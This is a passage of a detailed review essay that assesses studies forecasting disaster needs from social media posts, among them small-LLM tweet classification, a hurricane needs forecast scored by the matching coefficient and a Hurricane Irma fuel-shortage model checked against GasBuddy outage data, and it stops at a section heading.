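In *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026) tested seven small language models on HumAID. They wanted models that responders could run in the field without a reliable internet connection, so they used models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ran them on a laptop. The scores therefore don't measure how well the much larger leading models could do.

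The seven models had to assign each tweet to one of ten categories. They received the instructions that the HumAID workers had followed, but no practice examples. Alibaba's Qwen3 came first in every category except infrastructure damage, but its F1 was only 0.394 for "requests or urgent needs", compared with 0.894 for "injured or dead people".

All seven models had higher recall than precision on requests. The gap was extreme for Google's Gemma2, which had a recall of 0.819 and a precision of 0.090. It caught about four in five requests, but for each one it caught, it also flagged about ten tweets that the workers had put in other categories.

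Molek and colleagues tested whether the order of the categories in the instructions or the clarity of their definitions explained the low scores. Neither did, and they leave the cause open. Part of the cause is probably that requests are rare. They count 1,651 requests among 77,484 tweets, so a model that mislabelled 2 per cent of the other tweets as requests would add nearly as many false requests as there are real ones.

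The categories also overlap. The definition of a request includes urgent needs for money, blood and evacuation, while other categories cover donations and evacuations. An appeal for blood donors fits both "request" and "donation", so a model's "request" label would count as an error whenever the worker had chosen "donation". Some of the false alarms may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous tweet, though a planner would still have to sort through them.

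The second half of the study asked whether a request contains enough detail to act on. The researchers adapted a checklist that British emergency services use for reporting incidents. For a request, it asks whether the tweet states:

- where people need aid
- what kind of incident caused the need
- any hazards to aid workers
- how to get in or out
- what people need
- how many people need it.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, provided the reference scores by answering these questions for every tweet. On a sample of 60 tweets from three categories, it agreed with the lead author on 356 of 360 answers. The requests scored low.

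| Details stated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 410 | 637 | 445 | 141 | 18 | 0 |

Nine in ten requests contained two details or fewer, and a quarter contained none. The small models were fairly good at finding the more detailed ones. Gemma3 found 16 of the 18 tweets with four details and selected 97 tweets in total, so a responder would have had 94 per cent less to read.

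That ranking started from tweets that people had already labelled as requests. In a real emergency, the models would have to find the requests first, and their mistakes would carry over into the ranking. The checklist also gives every detail the same weight, although a crew can do little without a location. The researchers did not ask any responders whether they could act on a tweet with four details.

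### What rarity does to precision

Real requests are far scarcer in an ordinary stream of posts than in a labelled collection. Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Fusion Model for Consistent Crisis Response*, needed real requests to test automated replies. They started with 1,013,313 geotagged posts from American states affected by Harvey, Irma and Maria, written between 15 August and 12 October 2017. They ran three fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers on the posts and kept only those that all three classified as needs. That left 540 posts, or about one in 1,900.

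The true number may well be higher, since a request dropped out if even one classifier missed it. But suppose a million posts do contain 540 requests. A classifier finds 85 per cent of them and wrongly flags just 1 per cent of everything else. Its precision depends on the share of need posts in the stream:

precision = (recall × share) ÷ (recall × share + false alarm rate × (1 − share))

| Need posts per million | Found | False alarms | Precision |
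|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 425,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 85,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| 20,000 | 17,000 | 9,800 | 0.63 |
| 540 | 459 | 9,995 | 0.04 |

The classifier is equally good in every row. When 540 posts per million are real requests, it wrongly flags 22 posts for each real request it finds. To reach a precision of 0.80 without missing more requests, it could wrongly flag only about one in 8,700 of the posts that aren't requests.

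False alarms matter even if a forecaster uses only the daily count of flagged posts. If the number of real requests doubled from 540 to 1,080, the number of flagged posts would rise by only 4 per cent, from 10,454 to about 10,900. A small change in the number of false alarms, perhaps because people had started joking about the storm, could hide that doubling.

A test sample can also easily contain a much higher share of need posts than the full stream of posts. Song and colleagues report that their classifiers agreed with human checkers 95 per cent of the time. Working backwards from this figure and their chance-corrected agreement suggests that very roughly 14 to 30 per cent of the checked posts were needs. Agreement on such a sample can't establish how many false alarms the classifiers would produce across a million posts from the full stream.

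Researchers can reduce the problem by first searching for keywords, which raises the share of need posts among those that remain. Even then, need posts made up only 1 per cent of the Nepal posts and 0.25 per cent of the Italian ones. Requiring several classifiers to agree also removes false alarms, but each extra filter loses some genuine requests.

During Hurricane Sandy, the American Red Cross had volunteers do the final filtering of social media posts. *Examining hurricane–related social media topics longitudinally and at scale* (Murthy, Kurz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Red Cross gathered more than two million posts and narrowed them by keyword. Volunteers replied to 2,386 posts and passed 229 to the teams that provide food and shelter, and 88 led to a change on the ground.

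### Matching needs to offers

Once software has extracted the needed items, it can look for matching offers. NARMADA scores each pair of need and offer posts by the share of needed items that the offer includes. An offer of antibiotics and swabs would cover two of the four items in the Kathmandu post and score 0.5. The system suggests the best matches, and a volunteer decides which to accept. In the researchers' tests, the matching reached an F1 of 0.84 for Nepal and 0.87 for Italy.

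Those scores measure whether two posts concern the same goods. The formula ignores distance and quantity, so one box of antibiotics at the far end of the country scores as highly as a warehouse full of them nearby. Offers outnumbered needs in both earthquakes, by 1,333 to 499 in Nepal and 233 to 177 in Italy. These counts don't show that there was help to spare, because a single need post may represent thousands of people, while an offer may come from one person with a spare tent.

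### Posts that announce an evacuation

Many need posts describe a shortage that has already begun, but people also post about their plans to evacuate, which planners can use to prepare roads, fuel and shelters. Li, Hasan and Culotta (2022), in *Identifying Hurricane Evacuation Intent on Twitter*, looked for such posts before Hurricane Irma. They searched for words such as "evacuating" and "leaving", kept about 36,000 posts from people who appeared to live in Florida, and labelled 5,000 of them. Of these, 1,727 came from people who were leaving, 1,267 from people who were staying, and the rest were unclear or irrelevant.

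A fine-tuned BERT model scored an F1 of 0.83, only slightly above the 0.80 of a simple word-count method. The researchers used the simpler method to label the remaining posts, then compared the number of people announcing a departure with traffic on two motorways north of Orlando and with a survey of 645 Floridians. The correlations were 0.61 with traffic and 0.60 with the survey. They were only 0.35 and 0.41 when posts were chosen by wording patterns alone, so the classifier improved the match with both measures.

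The posts peaked late on 5 September, while the busiest day for departures in the survey was 8 September. Three days' warning would help anyone supplying petrol along the evacuation routes. Some people who were staying gave lack of fuel as the reason, and one wrote, "Not enough gas to get out of state."

Li and colleagues didn't test whether the early posts could predict the later traffic. Their correlations compare posts and traffic in the same three-hour periods, and the "leaving" category includes people who had already left. Florida had declared a state of emergency more than five days before landfall, which may have set off a burst of posts regardless of how many people eventually left. They claim only face validity for the comparison and suggest testing the method on other hurricanes.

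### What a correct label leaves out

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would leave most of the forecasting problem unsolved, because planners still wouldn't know what share of the people in need post at all. If the software correctly finds 200 requests for water in a town, the number of households that need water could be 400 or 40,000.

The labels are also poor at showing when people will need something. Yao and colleagues found that requests were most prominent early in the storms, when supplies might still get through. But the "Request" label covers both families who have run out of water and families who fear they soon will, and only posts from the second group give planners any lead time. To find out whether a rise in requests comes before a rise in need, researchers have to compare the posts with evidence of what happened later, and the easiest evidence to get is later posts.

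## Forecasts of needs scored against later posts

Researchers can check a forecast of needs against later posts quickly, without waiting for an agency to release its records. Nguyen and colleagues did this for Hurricanes Sandy, Harvey and Irma in *Forecasting People's Needs in Hurricane Events from Social Network*. They first circulated the paper in 2018 and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* in February 2022. They believed it was the first study dedicated to forecasting disaster needs from large amounts of social media and weather data. They wanted to give suppliers enough lead time to move goods before stores ran out.

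The model picked up patterns in what people post as a storm passes, but its main scores, all close to 0.88, greatly overstate how well it identified what people were running out of. The researchers also never tested it on days it hadn't trained on.

### From 350,000 tweets to 75 words

The researchers used keywords to collect about 150,000 tweets for Sandy (24 October to 2 November 2012), 140,000 for Harvey (23 August to 2 September 2017) and 60,000 for Irma (4 to 13 September 2017). They labelled 5,000 tweets by hand, trained a classifier on 70 per cent of them and tested it on the rest, where it reached a precision of 0.934 and a recall of 0.939.

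These scores are much higher than the F1 of 0.394 that the best small language model later achieved on HumAID's requests. Any tweet that expressed a concern counted as a need post, which probably explains much of the difference. Together with the reported accuracy of 0.932, the scores imply that slightly more than half of the test tweets were need posts. Song and colleagues looked for actual requests, without starting from a keyword search, and kept 540 of about a million posts.

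Nguyen and colleagues then used grammar software to extract the need words, such as "help" from "My mom needs help" and "trapped" from "She got trapped". They kept "trapped" because a trapped person needs help. They took the 40 most frequent words in each hour, used a dictionary of synonyms to merge variants such as "donate" and "donation", and compared the results with a list of accepted needs. They decided by hand whether to add or drop words that matched nothing on the list. The final list has 75 items.

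The method then reduces each hour in a given place to a set of words from that list. One of the paper's examples is a tweet reporting that the Kroger supermarket in Brazos Town Center, near Houston, had run out of water. The method would keep only "water" from this tweet. It would record the word the same way whether ten people or ten thousand posted it, and whether they wanted water, had just bought some or were describing a flood.

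### Turning a storm into a list of needs

The researchers borrowed the sequence-to-sequence, or encoder-decoder, design from machine translation. To translate French into English, the encoder compresses a French sentence into a set of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into English one word at a time. Here, the encoder takes in a description of the storm, and the decoder produces a list of need words.

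The description lists, in order, the place, the date, the number of days since the storm formed, the hour, the wind speed, the air pressure, and the storm's type and category. The researchers sorted every number into a band, such as a 5-mile-per-hour band for wind, and turned each band into a symbol that the network could treat like a word. In one of their examples, the input is Houston, 26 August, nine days after formation, 115 mph, 950 millibars, hurricane, category 3, and the output is "power light clothes".

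The encoder and decoder are both long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. At each step, the network calculates values between 0 and 1, called gates, that set how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new symbol to add and how much to pass on. After the last symbol, the encoder's memory summarises the whole description.

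The decoder starts from that summary and calculates a probability for every possible first word. Once it has output a word, it uses that word to help calculate the probabilities for the next one, and it continues until it outputs a marker that ends the list. The probability of a complete list is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₘ) = ∏ p(yₜ | vₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to n

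Here x₁ to xₘ are the symbols describing the storm, y₁ to yₙ are the need words, and vₜ is the summary of the storm that the decoder uses at step t. Suppose the network gives "power" a probability of 0.6, "light" 0.5 after "power", "clothes" 0.5 after those two, and ending the list there 0.8. The whole list has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.12. Training adjusts the network to make the lists people produced more probable.

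A mechanism called attention changes the summary vₜ from word to word. Before each word, the decoder gives every input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the encoder's outputs using those weights. In the examples Nguyen and colleagues plotted, the place had a high weight for "power", "aid" and "water", while the storm's type and category had high weights for "effort", "calm", "call" and "relief". They attribute the first pattern to people in Houston having power problems more often than people elsewhere, but the weights are equally consistent with people in Houston only posting about power more often.

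The trained network forecasts needs from only a place, a time and a weather reading, without any posts. The researchers' overview describes combining current needs with weather data to predict future needs, but neither the input they set out in detail nor their worked examples include need words. Posts supply both the lists used to train the network and those used to score it. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether reading posts during a storm helps anyone forecast the next day's needs.

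### Scores that an empty forecast can match

Nguyen and colleagues compared their network with three other models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the two before it. A plain LSTM generates text without a separate encoder and decoder. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short patterns in its input, ranks the needs by probability and outputs a fixed number of the most probable ones.

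| Model | Sandy | Harvey | Irma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.882 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.845 | 0.839 | 0.858 |
| N-gram | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| CNN | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.682 |

The encoder-decoder also had the highest score on 10 of Harvey's 11 days, losing narrowly to the plain LSTM on 1 September.

The researchers call these figures accuracy, but they are averages of the simple matching coefficient. It compares the forecast with the posts on each of the 75 words and counts the words on which they agree:

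matching coefficient = (words in both lists + words in neither list) ÷ 75

Most of the 75 words are absent in any given hour, so a forecast gets most of its score from correctly leaving words out. In one sample hour that the paper prints for Houston, 22:00 on 23 August, four of the words appeared in posts: "hope", "update", "money" and "call". The model forecast the last three. It was right on 74 of the 75 words, and the paper gives its score as 0.98. A forecast with no words in it would have been right on 71 of 75, or 0.95, which is higher than the plain LSTM (0.93) and the n-gram model (0.84) scored in that hour.

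By 17:00 on 29 August, when much of Houston was under water, the list had grown to 22 words. The model forecast 12 words, and nine were right: "help", "relief", "life", "donation", "money", "shelter", "rescue", "house" and "thing". It missed others, including water, food, power and boats.

| | 23 August, 22:00 | 29 August, 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the posts | 4 | 22 |
| Words forecast | 3 | 12 |
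| Words forecast correctly | 3 | 9 |
| Precision | 3/3 = 1.00 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 9/22 = 0.41 |
| Model's matching coefficient | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Empty forecast's matching coefficient | 71/75 = 0.95 | 53/75 = 0.71 |

The encoder-decoder model had a matching coefficient of 0.79, which seems high given that it found only about two in five of the 22 words. The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. In the same hour, the n-gram model found 11 of the 22 words, including "food", but added eight wrong ones. Its matching coefficient was lower, at 0.75, but the two models had almost the same F1, at 0.54 for the n-gram model and 0.53 for the encoder-decoder.

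Over the 11 sample hours printed in the paper, the model's coefficient averages 0.93, clearly better than the 0.85 for an empty forecast. The plain LSTM averages 0.86, barely above the empty forecast, and the n-gram model averages 0.80.

But the sample hours make the model look better than its average for Harvey as a whole, which was 0.875, or 9.4 errors across the 75 words. An empty forecast makes one error for every word that people posted, so it would do as well as the model if the average hour had 9.4 words. The sample hours average 11.5, but they all come from Houston, one of the two cities where people posted most about their needs. Quieter places probably had shorter lists. The researchers don't report the average length for the whole storm, so the model's advantage over an empty forecast could be small or nonexistent.

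The CNN scored poorly because the researchers made it output as many words as the longest list in the training data, even in quiet hours, and the matching coefficient penalises every surplus word. An empty forecast would have scored much better in the sample hours.

Many of the 75 words, such as "god", "thing", "hope", "calm" and "update", do not name physical supplies, yet forecasting "thing" correctly counts as much as forecasting "water" correctly. Seven of the words in the sample hours name something that a relief agency or utility could supply, and the model did worse on these than on the full list.

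| | Hours in which it appears in the posts | Hours in which the model forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 7 | 3 |
| Power | 5 | 1 |
| Shelter | 4 | 3 |
| Petrol ("gas") | 3 | 2 |
| Food | 2 | 0 |
| Boats | 2 | 1 |
| Rescue | 2 | 2 |

The model found 12 of the 25 appearances, a recall of 0.48, compared with 0.61 for all words. Its precision was perfect, since it never forecast one of these seven items in an hour when people hadn't posted about it. Eleven hours is a small sample, and the researchers chose which hours to print. Still, the model found "power" in only one hour out of five, although power is one of the easiest needs to anticipate during a hurricane.

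### Filling gaps in a storm that had ended

These weaknesses would matter less if the researchers had tested the model on days it hadn't trained on. Instead, they shuffled the hourly records, trained on 80 per cent and tested on the remaining 20 per cent. For any test hour, there was about a 96 per cent chance that at least one adjacent hour was in the training set. The model could learn what people in Houston posted at 13:00 and 15:00, then score well by predicting something similar for 14:00.

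This shows that a network can fill gaps in the record of a storm that has ended, but a planner on 25 August had no records from 26 August to use. The shuffled test breaks two of the six rules for a fair test because it neither limits the inputs to what a forecaster had at the time nor uses a storm absent from training.

The input would also have caused trouble in a live forecast. The network treats each date as a separate symbol, with no built-in order. If its training data stopped on 26 August, it would have learned nothing about the symbol for 27 August. The same problem would arise with "ten days since the storm formed" if the training data stopped at nine. Nguyen and colleagues could have replaced the date with the number of hours until expected landfall, which means much the same thing in every storm.

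The model's weather input comes from a historical record and covers the same hour as the posts. To list Houston's needs for 14:00 on 27 August, the model uses the wind and pressure at that time. Its lead time is therefore zero, which makes it a nowcast at best. Someone could use a weather forecast as input instead, but nobody knows how much forecast errors would worsen the results. The researchers' stated purpose, arranging supplies in advance, depends on how well the model works with forecasts.

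The researchers didn't compare their model with persistence either. Two of the sample hours are close enough together for one rough check. A persistence forecast repeating the list from 11:00 on 30 August would have scored 0.81 at 13:00. The model beat that with 0.92, while an empty forecast scored 0.80. However, the model may also have trained on the 12:00 list, which a persistence forecast issued at 11:00 couldn't use.

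To show the value of weather data, Nguyen and colleagues compared their main model with a version that used only previous needs as input. This comparison is the nearest thing to a persistence test in the paper. The version without weather data scored lower throughout Harvey, but the gap was widest on 23 August and had nearly closed by 2 September. They conclude that weather matters most while it is changing and less afterwards.

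That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. If previous needs were the only input to the second version, it lacked the place, date and hour as well as the wind and pressure. The date and hour are strong clues in a shuffled test, because the model can use them to match each hour to neighbouring hours in the training set. A cleaner comparison would have removed only the weather. Taken at face value, the result also weakens the case for forecasting from posts, because earlier posts predicted later ones less well than the calendar and the weather did.

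The "actual needs" used to score the forecasts came from the researchers' classifier and word extractor, and nobody had checked by hand that people in Houston lacked the things listed for a given hour. The researchers also built the list of 75 words from the whole collection, including the hours they later used for testing. In a live forecast, they would have had to choose the list before the storm and might have left out "boat".

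The test doesn't use official records, so a forecast of "no water needed" would score as correct wherever a network failure stopped people from posting.

### What the posts show about changing concerns

The study is more convincing as a description of what people posted. Harvey formed on 17 August, and at first the numbers of posts about it and of need posts showed no obvious trend. Both rose sharply on 23 August as the storm moved towards Texas, and need posts peaked on 27 August, two days after landfall. By 2 September, "rescue", "donation" and "volunteer" had fallen back to around the level of "supplies", "gas" and "fund".

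The shift in topics from supplies to rescue to donations comes from counting words by day, so it doesn't depend on the network, the shuffled test or the matching coefficient. Someone writing public information could find it useful to know that people were worrying about their pets as Harvey came ashore.

It is much less useful to a supplier. Relief agencies already know that people stock up before a hurricane and need rescuing during a flood. To add to that, they would have to use posts to predict something less obvious, such as which towns will run short first or whether this storm will differ from the last one. The map of need posts for Harvey highlights Houston and Dallas, both big cities, but Dallas is more than 200 miles from the worst of the flooding. Some of the Dallas posts may reflect concern for people in Houston.

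The order of topics in one storm may not hold in the next. "Power" and "food" were common in all three storms, but the most frequent words differed. For Harvey, they were "help", "donation" and "rescue". For Irma, "evacuate" was near the top, which the researchers attribute to the many mandatory evacuation orders. They didn't test whether a model trained on one of these storms could handle such differences in another.

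### Later studies, 2019 to 2026

No study seems to have re-run the model on a new hurricane under stricter conditions, although the data to do so now exist. Researchers could use the MASH posts that Yao and colleagues collected on Helene and Milton to check whether the same words become more and less common in the same order on other platforms.

The original team moved towards identifying current needs. In *NiRec*, Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) presented a prototype website that maps needs across Houston. They labelled 15,379 tweets that carried the Harvey hashtag and trained a classifier on each tweet's text, hour and location. It had a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.75. The researchers call this need prediction, but the classifier only labels the needs in the tweet it is given, so the map is a nowcast. For downtown Houston on 27 August, it listed boats, donations,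 shelter and volunteers. A dispatcher might well want such a map during a flood.

In *Public Health in Disaster*, Hoang, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024) also studied Harvey, using a public collection of about 400,000 tweets. They sorted the tweets by emotion, grouped the roughly 98,000 negative ones by topic and used a language model to name the groups. They made no forecast. Belcastro and colleagues cite the original study, but they too apply language models to current posts, which they summarise for responders.

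As recently as August 2026, *A Network-driven Framework for Public Event Forecasting via Dynamic Interaction Network Evolution* described research on social media and public events as mainly about response after the event, with little early warning or forecasting. Its method forecasts how networks of online interactions will change, so it too predicts online activity.

Among the successors, *Psychology-driven LLM Agents for Explainable Panic Prediction on Social Media* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a forecast for individual people. Liu and colleagues tried to predict whether each of 9,065 Twitter users from Hurricane Sandy would post something panicked afterwards, based on what that person had posted before the storm. Panic matters to suppliers because it can create shortages. Liu and colleagues give the example of salt in China after Japan's 2011 earthquake, when panic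 buying raised prices and made shortages worse.

Their method has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, play the part of each user:

1. Other software estimates the user's personality, usual mood, interests and writing style from the earlier posts.
2. The language model receives this profile with data about the storm and fills in a psychological questionnaire on preparedness as the user might.
3. From those answers, it estimates how likely the user is to panic, then writes the tweets the user would probably post.
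4. A classifier checks the invented tweets for panic. One panicked tweet is enough to count the user as panicked.

The method was right for 86 per cent of the 1,813 users in the test. Since 1,183 of them didn't panic, predicting that nobody would panic would have been right for 65 per cent. When the researchers removed the questionnaire, the panic estimate and a step that checks the invented tweets for consistency, accuracy fell to 66 per cent.

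Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, this team used earlier posts to predict later ones. But the input also includes physical data from after the storm struck, so a planner couldn't have run the same forecast beforehand. The training and test users all lived through the same hurricane, which DeepSeek-V3's training data may have covered extensively. The classifier that checks the generated tweets also labelled some of the real ones, so if it mistakes sarcasm for panic in both, the error could count as a correct prediction. Even a correct prediction of panic may not indicate need, since someone who panics online may have plenty of food at home.

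Two other recent projects forecast an index built from online activity. *Doğal Afetlerde Çevrimiçi Davranış Verilerine Dayalı İhtiyaç Tahmini ve Kaynak Tahsis Optimizasyonu* (Demir, 2025), a Turkish master's thesis, covers the earthquakes of 6 February 2023. Demir labelled 5,000 posts on X by whether they called for help, trained a BERT classifier on them, and combined the resulting counts of calls for help with Google searches into a score for each affected province. A regression model forecast the score for each of the next four days, and a second model used the forecasts to allocate search-and-rescue, health and logistics teams.

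Demir's work is much closer to what a relief agency needs, because it covers separate places and days and ends in a decision about where to send people. But it forecasts the online score itself, so an accurate forecast could still steer teams away from a ruined town with no phone signal. The model uses 33 variables, cut down from 113. The official disaster zone covered 11 provinces, so if each province is one data point per day, there are three times as many variables as places, and the model could fit the data by chance.

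Kiavash, Tanaltay and Akhavan (2026) studied the same earthquakes in *Can social media predict demand in humanitarian crises?* They used software to group posts on X by the supplies people asked for, extracted the place names and compared the results with government announcements and news reports. They conclude that social media plays a critical role in telling individual donors what survivors need as the situation changes. This conclusion is about communication, not forecasting, and the comparison covers needs people had already expressed. The government announcements are at least a separate source from the posts, though officials may also read X.

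*A Social Media-Driven Public Participatory Emergency Decision-Making Method* (2026) concerns demand for masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It builds an index of this demand from 3.3 million posts on the Chinese platform Weibo between December 2019 and April 2020, weighted by how strongly people felt and how much influence they had. A standard smoothing method then projects the index's recent level and trend forward. The forecasts were wrong by 3 per cent on average and beat two baselines.

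The 3 per cent is the error in predicting the index. To check whether the index followed real demand, the researchers compared it with the number of masks that the Red Cross in Wuhan distributed in March 2020, and found that it captured changes "during certain periods". The Red Cross figures may reflect how many masks the charity had available rather than how many people needed. But they count physical goods and were compiled without using Weibo posts.

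## A fuel shortage forecast checked against station outages

Fuel outages at filling stations are a better test of a forecast than later posts because they occur whether or not anyone posts about them. Khare and colleagues used tweets from Hurricane Irma to predict how many stations in eight Florida cities would have no fuel the next day, then compared their predictions with reported outages. The predictions were off by an average of 31 per cent over the three test days. The researchers call the results very accurate, but the persistence baseline would have had slightly smaller errors.

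### GasBuddy's record of empty stations

The outage figures come from GasBuddy, a private company with an app for finding petrol. It built a tracker during Hurricane Harvey to map which stations had fuel and power, then opened it to Florida, Georgia and the Carolinas before Irma. App users submit most of the information, according to WUSF (2017). Islam, Namilae and colleagues (2020) report in *Fuel shortages during hurricanes* that GasBuddy checks these submissions against users' locations, and that people downloaded the app 300,000 times in the run-up to Irma.

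GasBuddy's record of station outages had large gaps. On 7 September, drivers reported that 35.8 per cent of stations around Miami and Fort Lauderdale were empty, but GasBuddy didn't know the status of another 27 per cent, according to Fox Business (2017). The true share could have been anywhere from 36 to 63 per cent. A year later, during Hurricane Florence, GasBuddy found that its area percentages were too low because they had left out some outages (GasBuddy's *Florence live updates*).

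The figures also depend on the time of day. According to GasBuddy's *Hurricane Irma live updates*, 49 per cent of stations in West Palm Beach were out of fuel at 8:30 am on 8 September. Deliveries had cut that to 36 per cent by early afternoon, but the share rose to 53 per cent by the next morning. Khare and colleagues cite this page as their source but don't give the hour they used, and some of their figures don't match it. They put Naples at 54 per cent on 7 September and Tallahassee at 46 per cent on 8 September. For those days, GasBuddy reported 30 to 34 per cent for the Naples area and 24 to 34 per cent for Tallahassee.

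The Florida Department of Transportation's fuel report explains why stations ran out but doesn't include an official count of the empty ones. *Gov. Scott*, a press release from the Florida Division of Emergency Management, says that more than 60 per cent of stations in affected areas were empty at the peak, and 70 per cent in the most heavily travelled area. It credits only "data made publicly available", but the figures match GasBuddy's closely enough that the state was probably quoting the app.

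The U.S. Energy Information Administration received too few survey responses to publish a petrol price for Miami on 11 September, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Maria, Irma, and Harvey September 20 Event Summary (Report #39)* (2017) relies on GasBuddy for data on station outages. Using GasBuddy as ground truth was therefore reasonable. But when a phone network fails, its reports, like 211 calls, can stop in the same places as tweets.

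### From a million tweets to tomorrow's tweet count

The researchers began with 1,048,575 tweets that 111,801 people in Florida posted between 6 and 15 September 2017. The first of their method's four stages kept only tweets with words containing "gas", which left 4,070. The matching words include "nogas", "outofgas" and "gastateparks", the last of which is presumably a hashtag for Georgia's state parks.

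In the second stage, the researchers labelled all 4,070 tweets by hand, found 2,594 about a shortage and trained a support vector machine to identify them. The best version used five words ("gas", "get", "line", "out" and "station") and five topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. It had a precision of 0.985, a recall of 0.789 and an F1 of 0.88. Labelling every tweet as a shortage would have given an F1 of 0.78, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also chose this version because it scored highest on the test tweets, which inflates its scores slightly.

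The third stage forecasts how many shortage tweets people in each city will post tomorrow. The researchers tried three methods:

- **Poisson regression.** A Poisson distribution describes how many independent events happen in a fixed period, such as calls to a switchboard in an hour. The regression lets the expected number vary with circumstances. Here these are today's share of empty stations, the number of stations, the storm's predicted path and three-day cone, the days until it arrives, any watch or warning, and the wind speed.
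- **A time-series model.** This type of model, called ARIMA, predicts the next hour's tweets from the counts in recent hours and its own recent errors. It doesn't use the weather.
- **A hybrid.** This combines the other two by choosing the forecast Y that minimises a single penalty.

The hybrid's penalty is:

penalty = Poisson misfit on past days + Λ₁ × (eᵘ − Y × u) + Λ₂ × (Y − T)²

Here u is the natural logarithm of the Poisson forecast, T is the time-series forecast, and Λ₁ and Λ₂ are weights. The second term ties Y to the Poisson forecast and the third to the time-series forecast. The researchers set both weights to 1.

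With those weights, the penalty is lowest when Y = T + u/2. If the time-series model predicts 40 tweets and the Poisson model predicts 60, the hybrid predicts about 42, because half the logarithm of 60 is about 2. So the printed formula adds a small correction to the time-series forecast rather than giving a value midway between the two. The researchers report that the hybrid had the smallest errors of the three methods between 10 and 15 September, but they had used the 10 September figures for Miami and Naples to set its weights.

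They also list among their contributions the finding that shortage tweets follow a Poisson distribution. The evidence is mixed. One of the three statistical tests they ran on the hourly counts gave a p-value below 0.001 in every city. They read this as support, but it is normally a reason to reject the Poisson distribution. Tweets probably arrive in bursts, because many people react to the same news.

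The Poisson model forecast tweets less well two days ahead than one day ahead. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit explained below, fell from 0.78 to 0.45, and the current day's share of empty stations no longer helped the forecast.

Needing that share is a drawback, because a planner who can run the Poisson or hybrid forecast already knows how many stations are empty today, and a persistence forecast requires only that number.

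### From tweets to empty stations

The fourth stage is another Poisson regression, which converts the tweet forecast into a number of empty stations. The general equation is:

log(expected N) = α₀ + α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄ + α₅z₅

N is the number of stations without fuel the next day, α₀ is a constant, and each of the other α values is the estimated weight of one input. Since the left side is a logarithm, each input raises or lowers the expected number by a percentage.

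| Input | Estimated weight | Effect on the expected number of empty stations |
|---|---|---|
| z₁: population | −0.00000118 | 11% lower for every 100,000 more people |
| z₂: stations in the city | 0.0031 | 36% higher for every 100 more stations |
| z₃: tomorrow's shortage tweets, from stage three | 0.0030 | 3% higher for every 10 more tweets |
| z₄: days until the storm arrives | −0.138 | 13% lower for every extra day |
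| z₅: watch or warning | −0.208 | 19% lower |

The weight in the last row probably applies to cities with no hurricane warning. Khare and colleagues label this input "warningn" in their manuscript, and the weight would look wrong for cities with a warning, where more people should be buying fuel.

Suppose a hypothetical city has 400,000 people, 300 stations and no warning, the storm is overhead, and the forecast is 20 shortage tweets. Including the constant of 4.255, the right side of the equation adds up to 4.57, which gives a prediction of 96 empty stations. A forecast of 40 tweets would raise the prediction to 102.

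Tweets have even less effect in most of the real cities. People in Miami posted an average of 3.4 shortage tweets an hour, or about 81 a day, which raises the prediction by 27 per cent compared with no tweets. People in Jacksonville posted fewer than six a day on average, which raises the prediction by only 2 per cent.

Khare and colleagues don't explain what value z₄ takes once the hurricane has passed. If it stays at zero, it can't help predict the recovery. If it becomes negative, it raises the prediction by about 15 per cent a day while stations are refilling.

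### Reported accuracy and fit

The researchers trained this last model on data from 6 to 12 September and tested it on data from 13 to 15 September. Its mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the errors as a share of the true numbers, was 0.31. If 100 stations were out of fuel, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 69 or 131.

The root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 9.13, presumably measured in stations. An error of nine stations matters much more in a city with 20 empty stations than in one with 200, but the paper doesn't list how many stations were empty in each city.

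To find out how much the tweets contributed, the researchers compared three versions of the model by their pseudo-R²:

| Version | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| With tweets from the same day | 0.987 |
| With tweets from the previous day | 0.904 |
| Without tweets | 0.831 |

The formula is:

pseudo-R² = 1 − residual deviance ÷ null deviance

Deviance measures how far a model's predictions are from the actual values. The residual deviance is that of the model being tested, and the null deviance is that of a model that predicts the same number for every city every day. A score of 1 means the model fits perfectly, and 0 means its inputs did not improve the fit.

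A high score is fairly easy to get here. GasBuddy publishes percentages, so the researchers apparently multiplied them by the number of stations in each city to get N. A city with many more stations will nearly always have more empty ones, and the model is given the number of stations in each city. Much of the 0.831 may therefore reflect differences in city size.

More importantly, the comparison measures how closely each version of the model matches the data used to estimate it. Adding an input to a properly fitted model can't make that match worse, even if the input is useless for prediction. The researchers don't report the error of the version without tweets on 13 to 15 September, so their results can't show that tweets improved the forecast.

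The estimated weight for tweets is better evidence that they carry some information. It is 10.7 times its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. The real counts vary much more than they would under a Poisson model, so that ratio is too large. It is still about 3 after a rough correction, so the association between tweets and empty stations is probably real.

However, the equation doesn't include the previous day's outages. People tweet about a shortage when they find stations empty, so the tweets may only repeat what GasBuddy's figures already showed. A fair test would add the previous day's share of empty stations to the equation and check whether the tweets still improved the forecast.

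### Numbers that don't agree

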